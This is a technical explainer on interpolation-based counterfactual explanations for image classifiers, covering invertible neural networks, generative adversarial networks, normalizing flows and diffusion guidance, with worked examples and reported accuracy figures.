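# Interpolation-based explanations for image classifiers and whether they let users identify features in isolation

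## Counterfactual images and the question of isolated features

An interpolation-based explanation is a row of generated pictures that shows how an image would have to change for an image classifier to change its answer. The row begins with a picture that the classifier puts firmly in one class and changes in small steps until it reaches a picture that the classifier puts firmly in another. It is intended to help users see which properties of the image the classifier responds to.

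### From pixels to a class

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and puts out a class such as "cow" or "camel". It gets there by way of a number. Most of the network's layers serve to turn the image x into a long list of numbers, the feature vector z. The last layer multiplies each entry of z by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. In the notation of Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*:

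f(x) = w · z + b

This number is the logit, the classifier's raw score. A standard formula converts it into a probability (a logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88%). In a task with two classes, a positive logit means the classifier predicts one class and a negative logit means it predicts the other. With more classes, the network computes one logit for each and predicts the class with the largest. The logit carries more information than the predicted class. For example, a change to the image can lower the logit from 3 to 1, which makes the classifier less certain but doesn't change the predicted class.

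Training adjusts a network's weights until it classifies the training images correctly, but does not determine which attributes the network uses to do so. An attribute is any property of an image that a person can name, such as the colour of an animal or the scene behind it. A network trained to tell cows from camels may rely on grass and sand if the ground is easier to learn than the animals. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives this example and measures the effect on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. Only 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. A network with standard training classified 93.6% of the test images correctly, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Without those 240 images in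 the training set, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst combination, which is worse than guessing. A developer who tested only on images with the usual pairing of bird and background would see a good score and miss the problem.

A user who already suspects that a classifier relies on the background can test this directly. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, remove a visual cue from an image, leave the rest of the scene unchanged, and record how far the logit of the predicted class falls. A clear fall means that the classifier relied on the cue, even if the predicted class stays the same. But the test requires users to have a particular cue in mind and a clean way to remove it, and people most want explanations when nobody has yet thought of the cue responsible.

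### Why the nearest different image is usually useless

The idea behind interpolations comes from a discussion of loans. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to explain an automated decision by naming a small change that would have reversed it: an applicant with an income of £30,000 did not get the loan, and with £45,000 would have got it. The applicant need not understand anything about the inside of the system. Ideally the change is as small as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" with the other outcome. As a computation, the task is to find, for an input x and a desired score y′, the alternative x′ that minimises

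λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the gap between the score and the target y′, and the second penalises distance from the original image. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough to y′.

Finding the nearest input with a different class works well for a loan application, which has a handful of meaningful entries. The entries of an image are its pixel values, and a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 of them. With this many entries, the nearest input with a different class is usually an adversarial example, an image that looks like the original to a person but that the network misclassifies, such as a picture of a panda that it no longer classifies as a panda.

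Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), attributed this to small changes adding up across the image, with a larger total when there are more pixels. Suppose the logit were just a weighted sum of those 49,152 values, with weights of average size 0.01, and each value could take 256 shades between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by one shade, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, would be unnoticeable but would change the logit by about 1.9, enough to flip many predictions.

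The same thing happens in real networks, which are more complicated than a weighted sum, and bad training is not needed to cause it. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for convolutional networks (the classic design for images) with random weights, under mild assumptions about their shape. A single step of gradient descent on the input very probably flips the network's answer. For an input of d numbers, the length of that step is on the order of the input's length divided by √d. With 49,152 numbers, that is about half a percent of the input's length, up to a constant factor.

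A literal search for the closest possible world returns a picture with invisible noise in it, which explains nothing. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem. They called an adversarial perturbation a counterfactual "by a different name" and warned that, for images, it is at least as important for the result to be a *possible* world as a close one. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that the same optimisation problem produces both but distinguishes the concepts. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may truly belong to its new class, and the two also differ in how strictly they must stay close to the original. A handwritten six that turns into a five when it loses its lower-left stroke is a good counterfactual, and it shows that the classifier uses that stroke.

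Current definitions therefore add the condition that the image be plausible. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) defines a counterfactual as the nearest image with a different class that is also reasonably probable among real images of that class. A counterfactual image, then, is an altered version of an input that the classifier scores differently and that ideally looks real and stays close to the original.

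To keep the images realistic, researchers use a generative model, a network trained on many example images to produce new ones from a list of numbers called a code. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, search among codes instead of pixels. They encode the original image, change the code slightly in the direction that raises the target class's score, decode it, and repeat until the classifier predicts that class with high confidence.

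Searching over a generative model's codes instead of pixels should help because real images occupy only a small region of the space of all possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. The classifier was trained only on images in that region, so its training doesn't constrain its scores just outside it, and a search over pixels changes the score by the shortest route, which leads out of the region. A search over codes stays inside, to the extent that the generative model has learned the region's boundaries. In one example, the classifier labels a face "not blond". A search over pixels changed the label to "blond" with high confidence by adding what looks like unstructured noise, while a search over codes produced a face with visible, meaningful differences.

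However, a realistic counterfactual can misrepresent what the classifier uses. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's score can also rise and fall accidentally among realistic images. A search for the smallest realistic change may exploit one of these accidents and produce an adversarial example after all. They would rather have an ugly counterfactual that correctly reveals what the classifier uses than a beautiful one that does not.

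### What a viewer sees, and the alternatives

An interpolation extends a single counterfactual image into a sequence of generated images along which the classifier's score changes step by step. The sequence can continue past the point where the predicted class changes. This makes the difference visible to people, but it is then no longer the smallest change that would alter the class.

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduces two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, designed for experiments with people who have no expert knowledge. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and two at either end for the legs. One pair of legs sits inward, towards the middle of the body, in Peeky and outward in Stretchy. Colour, background, posture and block shape (from cubes to spheres) can all vary independently of the legs, so an experimenter can introduce misleading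 correlations. In the images that Sixt and colleagues used, Peekies tended to be blue and cubic, and Stretchies red and round.

Sixt and colleagues made these images by running the classifier, an invertible neural network, backwards. In a row that starts with a typical Peeky, the inner legs slide outward from left to right, the body shifts from blue towards red and the blocks grow rounder, while the background stays almost the same. It remains recognisably the same picture throughout, so the viewer only has to watch what changes.

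The most common alternative is the heatmap, an overlay that marks which pixels mattered to a prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients among the classic methods for producing one. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are, but people have to guess what about them mattered, a limitation that *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) treats as inherent in the approach. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlights its black eye and the red stripe on its head, but doesn't show whether their colour or their shape determined the prediction. Heatmaps are even less suited to attributes without a particular location, as *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes of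 size and colour. Dombrowski and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier could then ignore shape and rely on size. No heatmap would reveal this, but counterfactual images would show the squares growing and the circles shrinking.

In images of Peeky and Stretchy, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks occupy the same pixels. A classifier that used only colour and one that used only shape could therefore both produce a heatmap with a bright animal on a dark background, and nobody could tell from the heatmap which feature mattered.

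Concept explanations isolate features slightly better than heatmaps do. They show several images that produce the same pattern of activation inside the network and highlight the regions responsible. For the Northern Flicker, Achtibat and colleagues found that the examples for one pattern were all red patches, which is decent evidence that colour matters. This works when the examples have one thing in common and differ in everything else. If they are all blue animals made of cubes, with the whole body highlighted, the viewer can't tell whether colour or shape matters, as with a heatmap. For that reason, Sixt and colleagues predicted that concept explanations would do poorly on these animals.

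The simplest display, an example grid, uses no generated images. It sorts ordinary input images into columns by the classifier's logit. Sixt and colleagues arrange 50 images in ten rows and five columns, which run from "very certain" for Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" for Stretchy. Any attribute that the classifier uses should differ between the left and the right of the grid. But every other attribute varies too, so the viewer has to spot a tendency, such as more blue animals on one side and more red ones on the other. In a small trial by Schuessler and colleagues, with 30 participants and an earlier grid of 30 rows, 83% recognised that the leg position mattered, but only 43% found the planted colour bias and 47% a planted bias in the animals' rotation. These results leave considerable room for a better method. The grid is also a fair baseline for interpolations, because anyone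 with a classifier and a set of images can make one, while interpolations require a generative model.

### Three meanings of isolation

Sixt and colleagues expected interpolations to outperform the grid because "interpolations highlight features in isolation". That phrase can mean three things, and a row of images may isolate features in one sense but not the others.

Identifying features in isolation can mean telling relevant attributes apart from irrelevant ones. If the legs move while the background keeps exactly the same shade, the viewer concludes that the background is irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues warn that an attribute may still be relevant even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, since each counterfactual reveals only some of the things a decision depends on. Concluding that an attribute matters because it changed is safe only if the method never makes unnecessary changes.

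Isolation can also mean separating one relevant attribute from another, so that one row shows only the legs moving and a different row shows only the colour changing. Bender and colleagues give an example with faces, in which a classifier drops the label "blond" when the hair gets darker and also, less sensibly, when the person gains a beard. Two images, one for each change, show both effects. A single image with slightly darker hair and a little stubble might also flip the classifier, but the viewer could not tell which change was responsible. Bender and colleagues therefore prefer a large change to one feature over small changes to several, even when the small changes alter the image less overall.

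The remaining meaning of isolation concerns attributes that share the same pixels, which heatmaps cannot distinguish. An ideal row of images shows blue cubes turning into red cubes for a classifier that uses only colour, and into blue spheres for one that uses only shape. Viewers can easily tell these rows apart. If the cubes turn red and round at the same time, viewers can still see that both attributes changed, but they cannot tell how much each contributed to the score or whether one merely came along with the other.

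Which of these separations do interpolations achieve? Do people who study interpolations identify a classifier's relevant attributes more reliably than people who look at a grid of sorted examples?

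## Interpolation with invertible neural networks

Dombrowski and colleagues searched through the codes of a generative model, which takes two networks, a classifier to compute the score and a generator to generate the image. An invertible neural network (INN) does both. It works like any other classifier when run forwards and turns a feature vector into an image when run backwards. To get an image with a different logit, one changes the feature vector by simple algebra and runs the network in reverse, without any search.

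Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network that discards nothing until its last step, from features to classes, and that still learned to classify the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. This was not an obvious result, because many researchers believed that deep networks succeed by gradually discarding whatever doesn't help with the task. They also ran the network backwards along straight lines between the feature vectors of photographs, which interpolated between given pictures but not yet towards a different score.

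### Layers that can run backwards

Most calculations lose information. If a layer squares its input and puts out 9, the input may have been 3 or −3. INNs get round this with coupling blocks. A coupling block splits its input into two halves, x1 and x2, and changes only one of them, by an amount that depends on the other. In the version that Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, use, the block computes

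y1 = x2 + F(x1)
y2 = x1

Here F can be any continuous function whose output has the same shape as its input. In practice it is a small neural network with weights of its own. To undo the block, one computes

x1 = y2
x2 = y1 − F(x1)

The block can be inverted even if F cannot, because it passes x1 on unchanged, and the inverse pass can use x1 to recompute F(x1) and subtract it. For example, suppose F squares its input, which is not an invertible operation, and x1 = 3 and x2 = 5. The block outputs y1 = 5 + 9 = 14 and y2 = 3. The inverse pass reads x1 = 3 from y2, recomputes F(3) = 9, and recovers x2 = 14 − 9 = 5.

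A single block copies half of its input unchanged, but it also swaps the halves, so the next block changes the copied half. If F doubles its input in the next block, the pair (14, 3) becomes (3 + 28, 14) = (31, 14), and neither of the original numbers is left. A long stack of such blocks can compute complicated functions, and undoing the blocks in reverse order inverts the stack.

The additive block above only shifts x2. An affine coupling block also scales it, giving y2 = x2 · exp(s(x1)) + t(x1), where s and t are again small networks and y1 is a copy of x1. The inverse subtracts t(x1) from y2, then multiplies by exp(−s(x1)). Affine blocks are more flexible than additive ones but more prone to failure because of rounding.

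A classifier also has to combine information from distant parts of an image, and it usually does so by shrinking the image in stages. The common method, max-pooling, keeps only the largest of four neighbouring values. If one row contains 10 and 12 and the row below contains 6 and 8, max-pooling keeps 12 and discards the other three. An INN can instead keep all four values as separate channels, which turns an image of height h, width w and c channels into one of height h/2, width w/2 and 4c channels. Sixt and colleagues use this scheme. Zhuang's group instead uses a wavelet transform, which in its simplest form stores the average of the four values (here 9) and three contrasts: left against right (−1), top against bottom (2) and one diagonal against the other (0). The top left value is then 9 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 10, and similar sums recover the other three.

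An invertible neural network (INN) loses no information, so its feature vector must have as many entries as the image has pixel values, which is 49,152 for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) presents an INN for ImageNet whose last layer works on 150,528 features. The last layer of a ResNet-50, the conventional network whose layout the INN copies as far as possible, works on 2,048.

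The inversion can be very accurate in practice. Zhuang and colleagues trained a 110-layer INN on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and reconstructed the input images from the output of the last block. The distance between the original and the reconstruction was around one millionth.

### Keeping the pictures realistic

Every feature vector corresponds to exactly one image, but that image need not look real. As with the search over pixels, training on labels alone doesn't constrain how the network behaves away from real images, which is where interpolation leads. INNs that produce explanations therefore usually train on both a classification loss, which penalises wrong labels, and a likelihood loss, which penalises assigning real images a low probability.

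An INN can assign probabilities to images because it translates between images and feature vectors one to one. The designer picks a simple distribution for the feature vectors, typically a bell-shaped cloud around the origin, and the change-of-variables formula converts it into a distribution over images. If φ stands for the network's forward computation, so that z = φ(x), then

log p(x) = log p_Z(φ(x)) + log |det J|

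The last term corrects for stretching. For example, suppose a network has one input and doubles it, so z = 2x. An interval of width 0.1 in x then becomes one of width 0.2 in z. Both must contain the same probability, so the density is twice as high in x. At x = 0, z is also 0, where the standard bell curve has a height of about 0.40, so p(x) is about 0.80. With many inputs, J (the Jacobian) is the table of how strongly each entry of z changes with each entry of x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the network stretches volumes near x.

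For 49,152 inputs that table has 2.4 billion entries, and computing its determinant at every training step would be infeasible for an ordinary network. Coupling blocks make the determinant easy to compute. An additive block shifts values without stretching them, so its factor is 1. Gerken (2023) explains in lecture slides that the factor for an affine block is the product of all the scalings exp(s), so its logarithm is the sum of the s(x1) values. The logarithm for a series of blocks is the sum of their individual logarithms.

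Training then raises log p(x) for real images. The first term of the formula pulls their feature vectors towards the centre of the cloud, and the second keeps them from collapsing into a point by penalising shrinkage. Together they spread the training images over the cloud. A moderate step away from one image's feature vector therefore tends to end near those of other plausible images, where the inverse produces a plausible picture. Sixt and colleagues attribute the realistic look of their images to this likelihood loss, L_un. Their network minimises L_un + β · L_sup, where L_sup is the classification loss and β a weight. The formula doesn't guarantee a realistic picture, and how well the method works depends on the data and the size of the network.

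The likelihood loss also helps keep the inverse numerically accurate. Computers round numbers, and if a network shrinks some direction by a factor of 1,000, its inverse magnifies the rounding errors in that direction by 1,000. The term log |det J| is the sum of the logarithms of all the stretching factors, so a factor of 0.001 lowers it by 6.9, and training with this loss strongly discourages such shrinkage. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. An affine INN trained only to classify got 89.07% of the test images right, but its inverse failed completely, with infinite reconstruction errors. Its smallest stretching factor was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², so the inverse could magnify an error about 500 billion times. Adding a small amount of likelihood loss reduced the reconstruction error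 to about 0.001. Accuracy was similar, at 89.71%, so it would not have revealed the failure of the first network's inverse. The additive version stayed invertible even without this loss, though less precisely.

### From a score to a picture

With an INN in hand, the interpolation takes three lines. Recall that the logit is f(x) = w · z + b, here with z = φ(x). Add α times the weight vector w to z, where α is a number of one's choice. The new logit is

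w · (z + αw) + b = f(x) + α(w · w)

so the logit changes by α times the squared length of w. The picture that belongs to the new feature vector is

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

Setting α to (y′ − f(x)) / (w · w) gives the logit y′. The step along w is the shortest one in feature space that changes the logit by a given amount.

An example with two-pixel images shows the whole procedure. Let φ be the coupling block from above with F squaring its input, so that the first feature is x2 + x1² and the second is x1. (Brightness may be negative here.) Let w = (2, 1) and b = −1. The squared length of w is 5, so a step with α = 1 raises the logit by 5. The original image is (0, −2), with features (−2, 0) and a logit of −5.

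| α | Features z + αw | Logit | Image (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 0) | −5 | (0, −2) |
| 0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 | (0.5, −1.25) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, −1) |
| 1.5 | (1, 1.5) | 2.5 | (1.5, −1.25) |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 5 | (2, −2) |

The features move in a straight line and the logit rises in equal steps, but the image follows a curve. Its second pixel brightens and then darkens back to its original value. Someone who compared only the first and last images would wrongly conclude that this pixel is irrelevant. The classifier's logit is 2(x2 + x1²) + x1 − 1, which depends on both pixels. Showing the intermediate images helps here, but it may not help as much with real interpolations.

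### Which direction, and how far

Zhuang and colleagues go only as far as the decision boundary, where two classes are equally probable. With several classes, each class i has its own weight vector w_i and constant b_i, and the boundary between classes i and j consists of the points where

(w_i − w_j) · z + b_i − b_j = 0

This is a flat surface in feature space. They project the image's feature vector onto it by finding the nearest point on the boundary, then run the network backwards from that point and from the points on the way to it. In the two-pixel example, the projection is the row with a logit of 0. Their explanation is the difference between the original image and the image on the boundary. They tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with an INN that was more than 99% accurate. When an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded, and a 7 moving towards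 2 gained a line at the bottom. Both changes make sense. But an image on the boundary is ambiguous by construction, and the nearest point in feature space may not be the nearest in pixels or look the most similar to the original.

Hvilshøj, Assent and Iosifidis (2021), in *ECINN*, use a different direction and go further. (The name stands for "Efficient Counterfactuals from INNs".) Their network has no separate final layer. It assigns each class y a bell-shaped cloud of its own in feature space, with a centre μ_y, and predicts the class whose centre is nearest. Between a class p and a class q this again gives a flat boundary, w · z + b = 0, with

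w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −½(μ_p + μ_q) · w

They don't step along w, however. They take all training images that the network assigns to p, average their feature vectors, do the same for q, and step along the difference Δ between the two averages. The reasoning is that backgrounds, orientations and the like should cancel out when one averages over many images, so that mostly class-related differences remain. The new image is φ⁻¹(z + αΔ), and they compute it for two values of α. The first puts the image exactly on the boundary:

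α₀ = −(w · z + b) / (w · Δ)

The second is a rule of thumb for a picture that the network assigns to q with high confidence:

α₁ = 4/5 + α₀/2

If an image's features lie exactly at the average of p and the class averages match the model's centres, α₀ is 0.5 and α₁ is 1.05. The first step then goes halfway to the other class's average, and the second goes slightly past it. The rule fails if an image lies so deep inside its class that α₀ exceeds 1.6, because α₁ is then smaller than α₀ and the "confident" picture doesn't reach the boundary. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the intended class, but they observed it in practice.

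Generating each picture takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas some competing methods evaluate the classifier a thousand times. On MNIST, a three turns convincingly into each of the other nine digits, and a narrow, slanted one becomes a narrow, slanted zero. The method also turned frowning faces into smiling ones and back, with target-class probabilities above 99.99% for the confident versions, while hair, skin colour and background stayed visibly the same. It had more trouble with opening and closing mouths. Some of those faces look unrealistic, and a few pictures contain small artefacts. Hvilshøj's group suspects that its networks, with about 40 million parameters, were too small, and expects that around 200 million would help.

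In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Through Invertibility*, Sixt and co-authors follow the weight vector but add a kind of row in which the score stays the same. They call the pictures in it isofactuals. If a direction v is perpendicular to w, so that w · v = 0, a step along v leaves the logit unchanged. Subtracting the part of any direction v that lies along w makes it perpendicular to w, which gives v − ((w · v) / (w · w))w. The resulting pictures show how much an image can vary without changing the classifier's score.

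Features that vary in such a row can still matter to the classifier, because their effects can cancel. In the two-pixel example, v = (1, −2) is perpendicular to w. A step along v leads from the image (0, −2) to the image (−2, −5), and the logit is −5 for both. Both pixels have changed, and both matter to this classifier, but their effects on the logit cancel. With Peeky and Stretchy, the legs could slide outward while the body turns bluer, without changing the score.

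*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed how much an image can change while its scores stay constant. The INN in this study uses the first entries of its output directly as logits, one per class, and does not use the others for classification. The researchers combined the logits from one ImageNet photograph with all the other entries from a second one, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A search over pixels produced approximately the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the effect is not limited to invertible networks.

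### What exact inversion guarantees

If an INN turns the feature vector z + αw into an image, feeding that image back into the network gives z + αw again, and therefore the same predicted logit. The score shown beside the image is thus the one that the network being explained assigns to it. With a separate generator, an unexpected change may come from the generator (it may have learned to draw smiles with raised cheeks, for example), and users need further tests to find out whether the classifier responds to it. Sixt and colleagues regard exact invertibility as the main advantage of INNs for counterfactuals.

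The match is exact in theory, but image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so software has to round the inverted picture and clip any values outside that range before anyone can look at it. More seriously, the inverse may fail on images unlike the training data. Behrmann and colleagues trained Glow, the published INN on which Sixt's network is based, on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but 37% of its reconstructions of texture photographs had infinite errors. An interpolation can run into the same problem if it produces images too different from the training data. Researchers can easily check the match by running the picture that users will see through the network once more and comparing the logits.

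A perfect inverse does not determine which attributes the picture should change. If the class averages in the two-pixel example differ by Δ = (2.5, 0), ECINN's formula gives α₀ = 1, the features (0.5, 0) and the image (0, 0.5). The earlier step along w reached the boundary at the image (1, −1). Both pictures start from the same original and have a logit of 0, but one route changes both pixels and the other changes only the second. Invertibility guarantees both scores, but it does not show that a pixel or a colour changed because the change was necessary to alter the classifier's score. It therefore does not settle whether features are isolated in any of the three senses.

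### What it costs

The guarantee holds only for classifiers that are invertible. A hospital or company that already uses a conventional network can't invert it and would have to train an INN to replace it. If the INN were trained to imitate the old network, its interpolations would explain the INN rather than the old network.

How much accuracy does the replacement lose? Hvilshøj and colleagues trained INNs and Inception-V3, a conventional network, to recognise four properties of celebrity faces. The error rates were:

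| Property | INN | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 7.42% | 6.62% |
| High cheekbones | 14.38% | 13.74% |
| Lipstick | 4.87% | 5.70% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.68% | 10.84% |

The INN did better than Inception-V3 on the lipstick task and somewhat worse on the others. The differences are small, but the comparison is rough. Inception-V3 was given higher-resolution images of the faces but was trained for only nine rounds, with untuned settings. Each task also has only two possible answers.

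ImageNet is a harder test, and accuracy on it depends on how much weight the training puts on realistic images. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (Ardizzone, 2020) introduced a loss in which a single number, β, controls this trade-off. Both ECINN and Mackowiak and colleagues use it. With β = 1, the value that ECINN uses for faces, Mackowiak's network classified 67.30% of the ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 77.40% for ResNet-50. Accuracy rose steadily with β and reached 76.27% when only the classification loss was left. The gap to ResNet-50 is therefore closer to ten percentage points for a network whose pictures are supposed to be realistic, and shrinks to about one point only when the network isn't trained to model images at all. The INN also needed about twice as many parameters and twice as much computation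 as ResNet-50. However, the version with β = 1 was less overconfident. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 99.7%, its errors were 3.87 times as frequent as they should have been, compared with 6.75 times for ResNet-50.

For example, Jacobsen and colleagues report an ImageNet error of 29.50% for the network from the experiment with exchanged logits. This is worse than ResNet-50 (24.70%) but slightly better than the smaller ResNet-18 (30.43%).

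Some newer work saves effort by making only part of the classifier invertible. In *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation*, Cao, Krieger and colleagues (2025) sort telescope images of galaxies into ten shapes. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, with one part for the class and another for everything else, and a small INN classifies the first part. To explain a decision, the system moves the INN's output across the class boundary and inverts the INN exactly, and a decoder turns the new code into an image. Round galaxies become elongated and central bulges appear or vanish, while the background stays the same. The classifier is about 80% accurate.

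But the encoder and decoder are not inverses of each other, so the displayed image is no longer guaranteed to get the intended score when it is fed back in. The displayed image is the original photograph plus the difference between two decoded images. Compression also removes fine detail. Several kinds of spiral galaxy differ mainly in their arms, and the counterfactual images for these classes look almost the same because the encoder keeps little information about the arms. *Looking in the Mirror* (2025) moves further from exact inversion by learning a map from a classifier's feature space back to images.

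## Interpolation for classifiers that cannot be inverted

An ordinary classifier discards most of the information in an image, so many different images share the same feature vector. Adding αw to that vector therefore does not determine a single new image. A separate generative model has to produce one, and it may introduce changes that do not come from αw.

### A generator trained on the classifier's scores

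*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) presented an early solution. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images while a competing network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The method divides the classifier's probability range into equal bins (a width of 0.1 gives ten). An encoder E compresses the original image x into a code, and the generator G turns the code and a bin number c into a new image, G(E(x), c). Supplying each bin number in turn produces a row of images.

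The generator is trained with three kinds of loss. For the adversarial loss, the discriminator receives each picture together with its bin number, so the generator must produce pictures that resemble the real images in that bin. A classifier loss penalises any gap between the requested probability and the probability the classifier assigns to the new picture. Reconstruction losses require the generator to return the original image when it is given the original bin, including when the image has first been changed to match another bin. The requested and actual scores agreed almost perfectly for a classifier of young and old faces, but less well for smiles.

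The discriminator can lead the generator to change features that the classifier doesn't use, which misleads anyone trying to learn about the classifier. Suppose that smiling people in the dataset wear lipstick more often, but the classifier uses only the shape of the mouth. The real images in the highest bin then contain more lipstick, and a generator that adds lipstick along with the smile matches them better. The classifier loss doesn't penalize this, because lipstick doesn't affect the score. A viewer would see the lips turn red and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses their colour.

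Singla and colleagues tested whether their rows could expose a biased classifier. They trained one smile classifier on data in which all smiling faces were male and another on balanced data, then used a separate gender classifier to check the generated faces. In pictures made to look "not smiling", the gender differed from the original in 35% of cases for the biased classifier and 8% for the unbiased one. In pictures made to look "smiling", it differed in 12% and 7% of cases. This suggests that the rows reflect what the classifier learned, but they acknowledge that a GAN trained on biased data also reproduces the bias.

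The method requires training a new GAN for each classifier. It also finds only one route across the class boundary, as *DISSECT* (2021) points out, so it can't show two relevant attributes in separate rows.

### Searching the codes of an independent generator

Dombrowski and colleagues keep the classifier out of the generator's training. Their generator g is a normalizing flow, which is an INN trained only to model images. Each step of their search updates the image's code z:

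z ← z + λ · ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z

where f_t is the classifier's probability for the target class t and λ sets the step size. The search stops when this probability exceeds a threshold, 99% in most of their experiments.

A small example shows why this search stays near realistic images. Suppose images have two pixels, and real images vary by about 1 in the first but only about 0.01 in the second. A flow that has learned this is g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01 · z₂). Suppose also that the classifier's score is x₁ + 20x₂. Training barely penalized the large weight on x₂ because x₂ hardly varied. A search over pixels moves in the direction (1, 20), almost straight out of the region of real images. In terms of codes, the score is z₁ + 0.2z₂, so a search over codes moves in the direction (1, 0.2), which changes the image by (1, 0.002), almost entirely in the first pixel.

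In general, a small step changes the image by λ · J · Jᵀ · ∇f_t, where ∇f_t is the gradient with respect to the pixels and J records how strongly each pixel responds to each entry of the code. The gradient is therefore multiplied by the flow's stretching factor twice, so the image hardly moves in directions in which real images barely vary. Dombrowski's group proved that, for a well-trained flow, movement out of the region of real images shrinks to zero as that region gets thinner. They also tried both searches on points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the spiral was 2.34 for the ordinary search and 0.01 for the search over codes.

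The algorithm returns only the final image, but every intermediate code also decodes to an image, so a researcher could show them in a row. The flow doesn't depend on the classifier, so a researcher can also keep the flow fixed and swap the classifier. If two classifiers produce different pictures from the same original, the difference must come from the classifiers. Changes that appear in both pictures could still come from the generator.

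Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski's group also tried GANs. GANs have no exact inverse, so the search has to start from an approximate reconstruction of the original photograph. In one case, the reconstruction failed to reproduce a person's arm properly. A viewer who compares the photograph with the counterfactual could wrongly attribute to the classifier a change that happened before the search. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction is safer. An INN avoids this problem because the row starts from the original image.

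The GAN experiments also included faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which the researchers shrank to 64 by 64 before giving them to the classifier. Much of the fine detail in the large pictures therefore can't have affected the score.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. To train one, researchers mix real images with random noise, and a network learns to predict the noise. If x₀ is the real image, ε the noise and α_t the strength of the image at step t, the mixture is

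x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

To generate an image, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To make a counterfactual, it starts from the original image with some noise added, to keep the rough layout, and adjusts each step to raise the score for the target class.

Classifiers usually train on clean images, so their response to noisy ones is a poor guide. DiME, an early method of this kind, generates a complete clean image at every step and computes the nudge from that. This is slow because the computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, instead estimate the clean image by solving the equation above for x₀, with the predicted noise in place of ε. Their nudge combines the direction that raises the classifier's score with the direction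 that reduces the distance to the original image. They chose a diffusion model trained without class labels so that all class-specific features would have to come from the classifier.

This worked only for robust classifiers, which are trained to resist adversarial examples. With an ordinary classifier, the pictures hardly changed. Augustin's group therefore added a robust classifier as a helper. If the direction that raises the helper's score is more than 30 degrees from the direction that raises the explained classifier's score, they tilt it until the angle is 30 degrees. The step still raises the explained classifier's score. However, at 30 degrees, the part of the step at right angles to the explained classifier's direction is half as long as the whole step, and that part comes from the helper, so a viewer can't tell which classifier caused a visible change.

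Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) found in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that the helper confounds the results, and replaced it with a filter. Their diffusion model accepts a class label or a text description, so it can predict the noise with and without the target class. The difference between the two predictions is the diffusion model's direction towards that class. The filter compares this with the classifier's direction in each patch of the compressed image and sets the classifier's contribution to zero where the two disagree too much. The class label then adds nothing to the picture directly, but it determines which of the classifier's contributions are kept. If a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, the filter might remove the change that would reveal this reliance.

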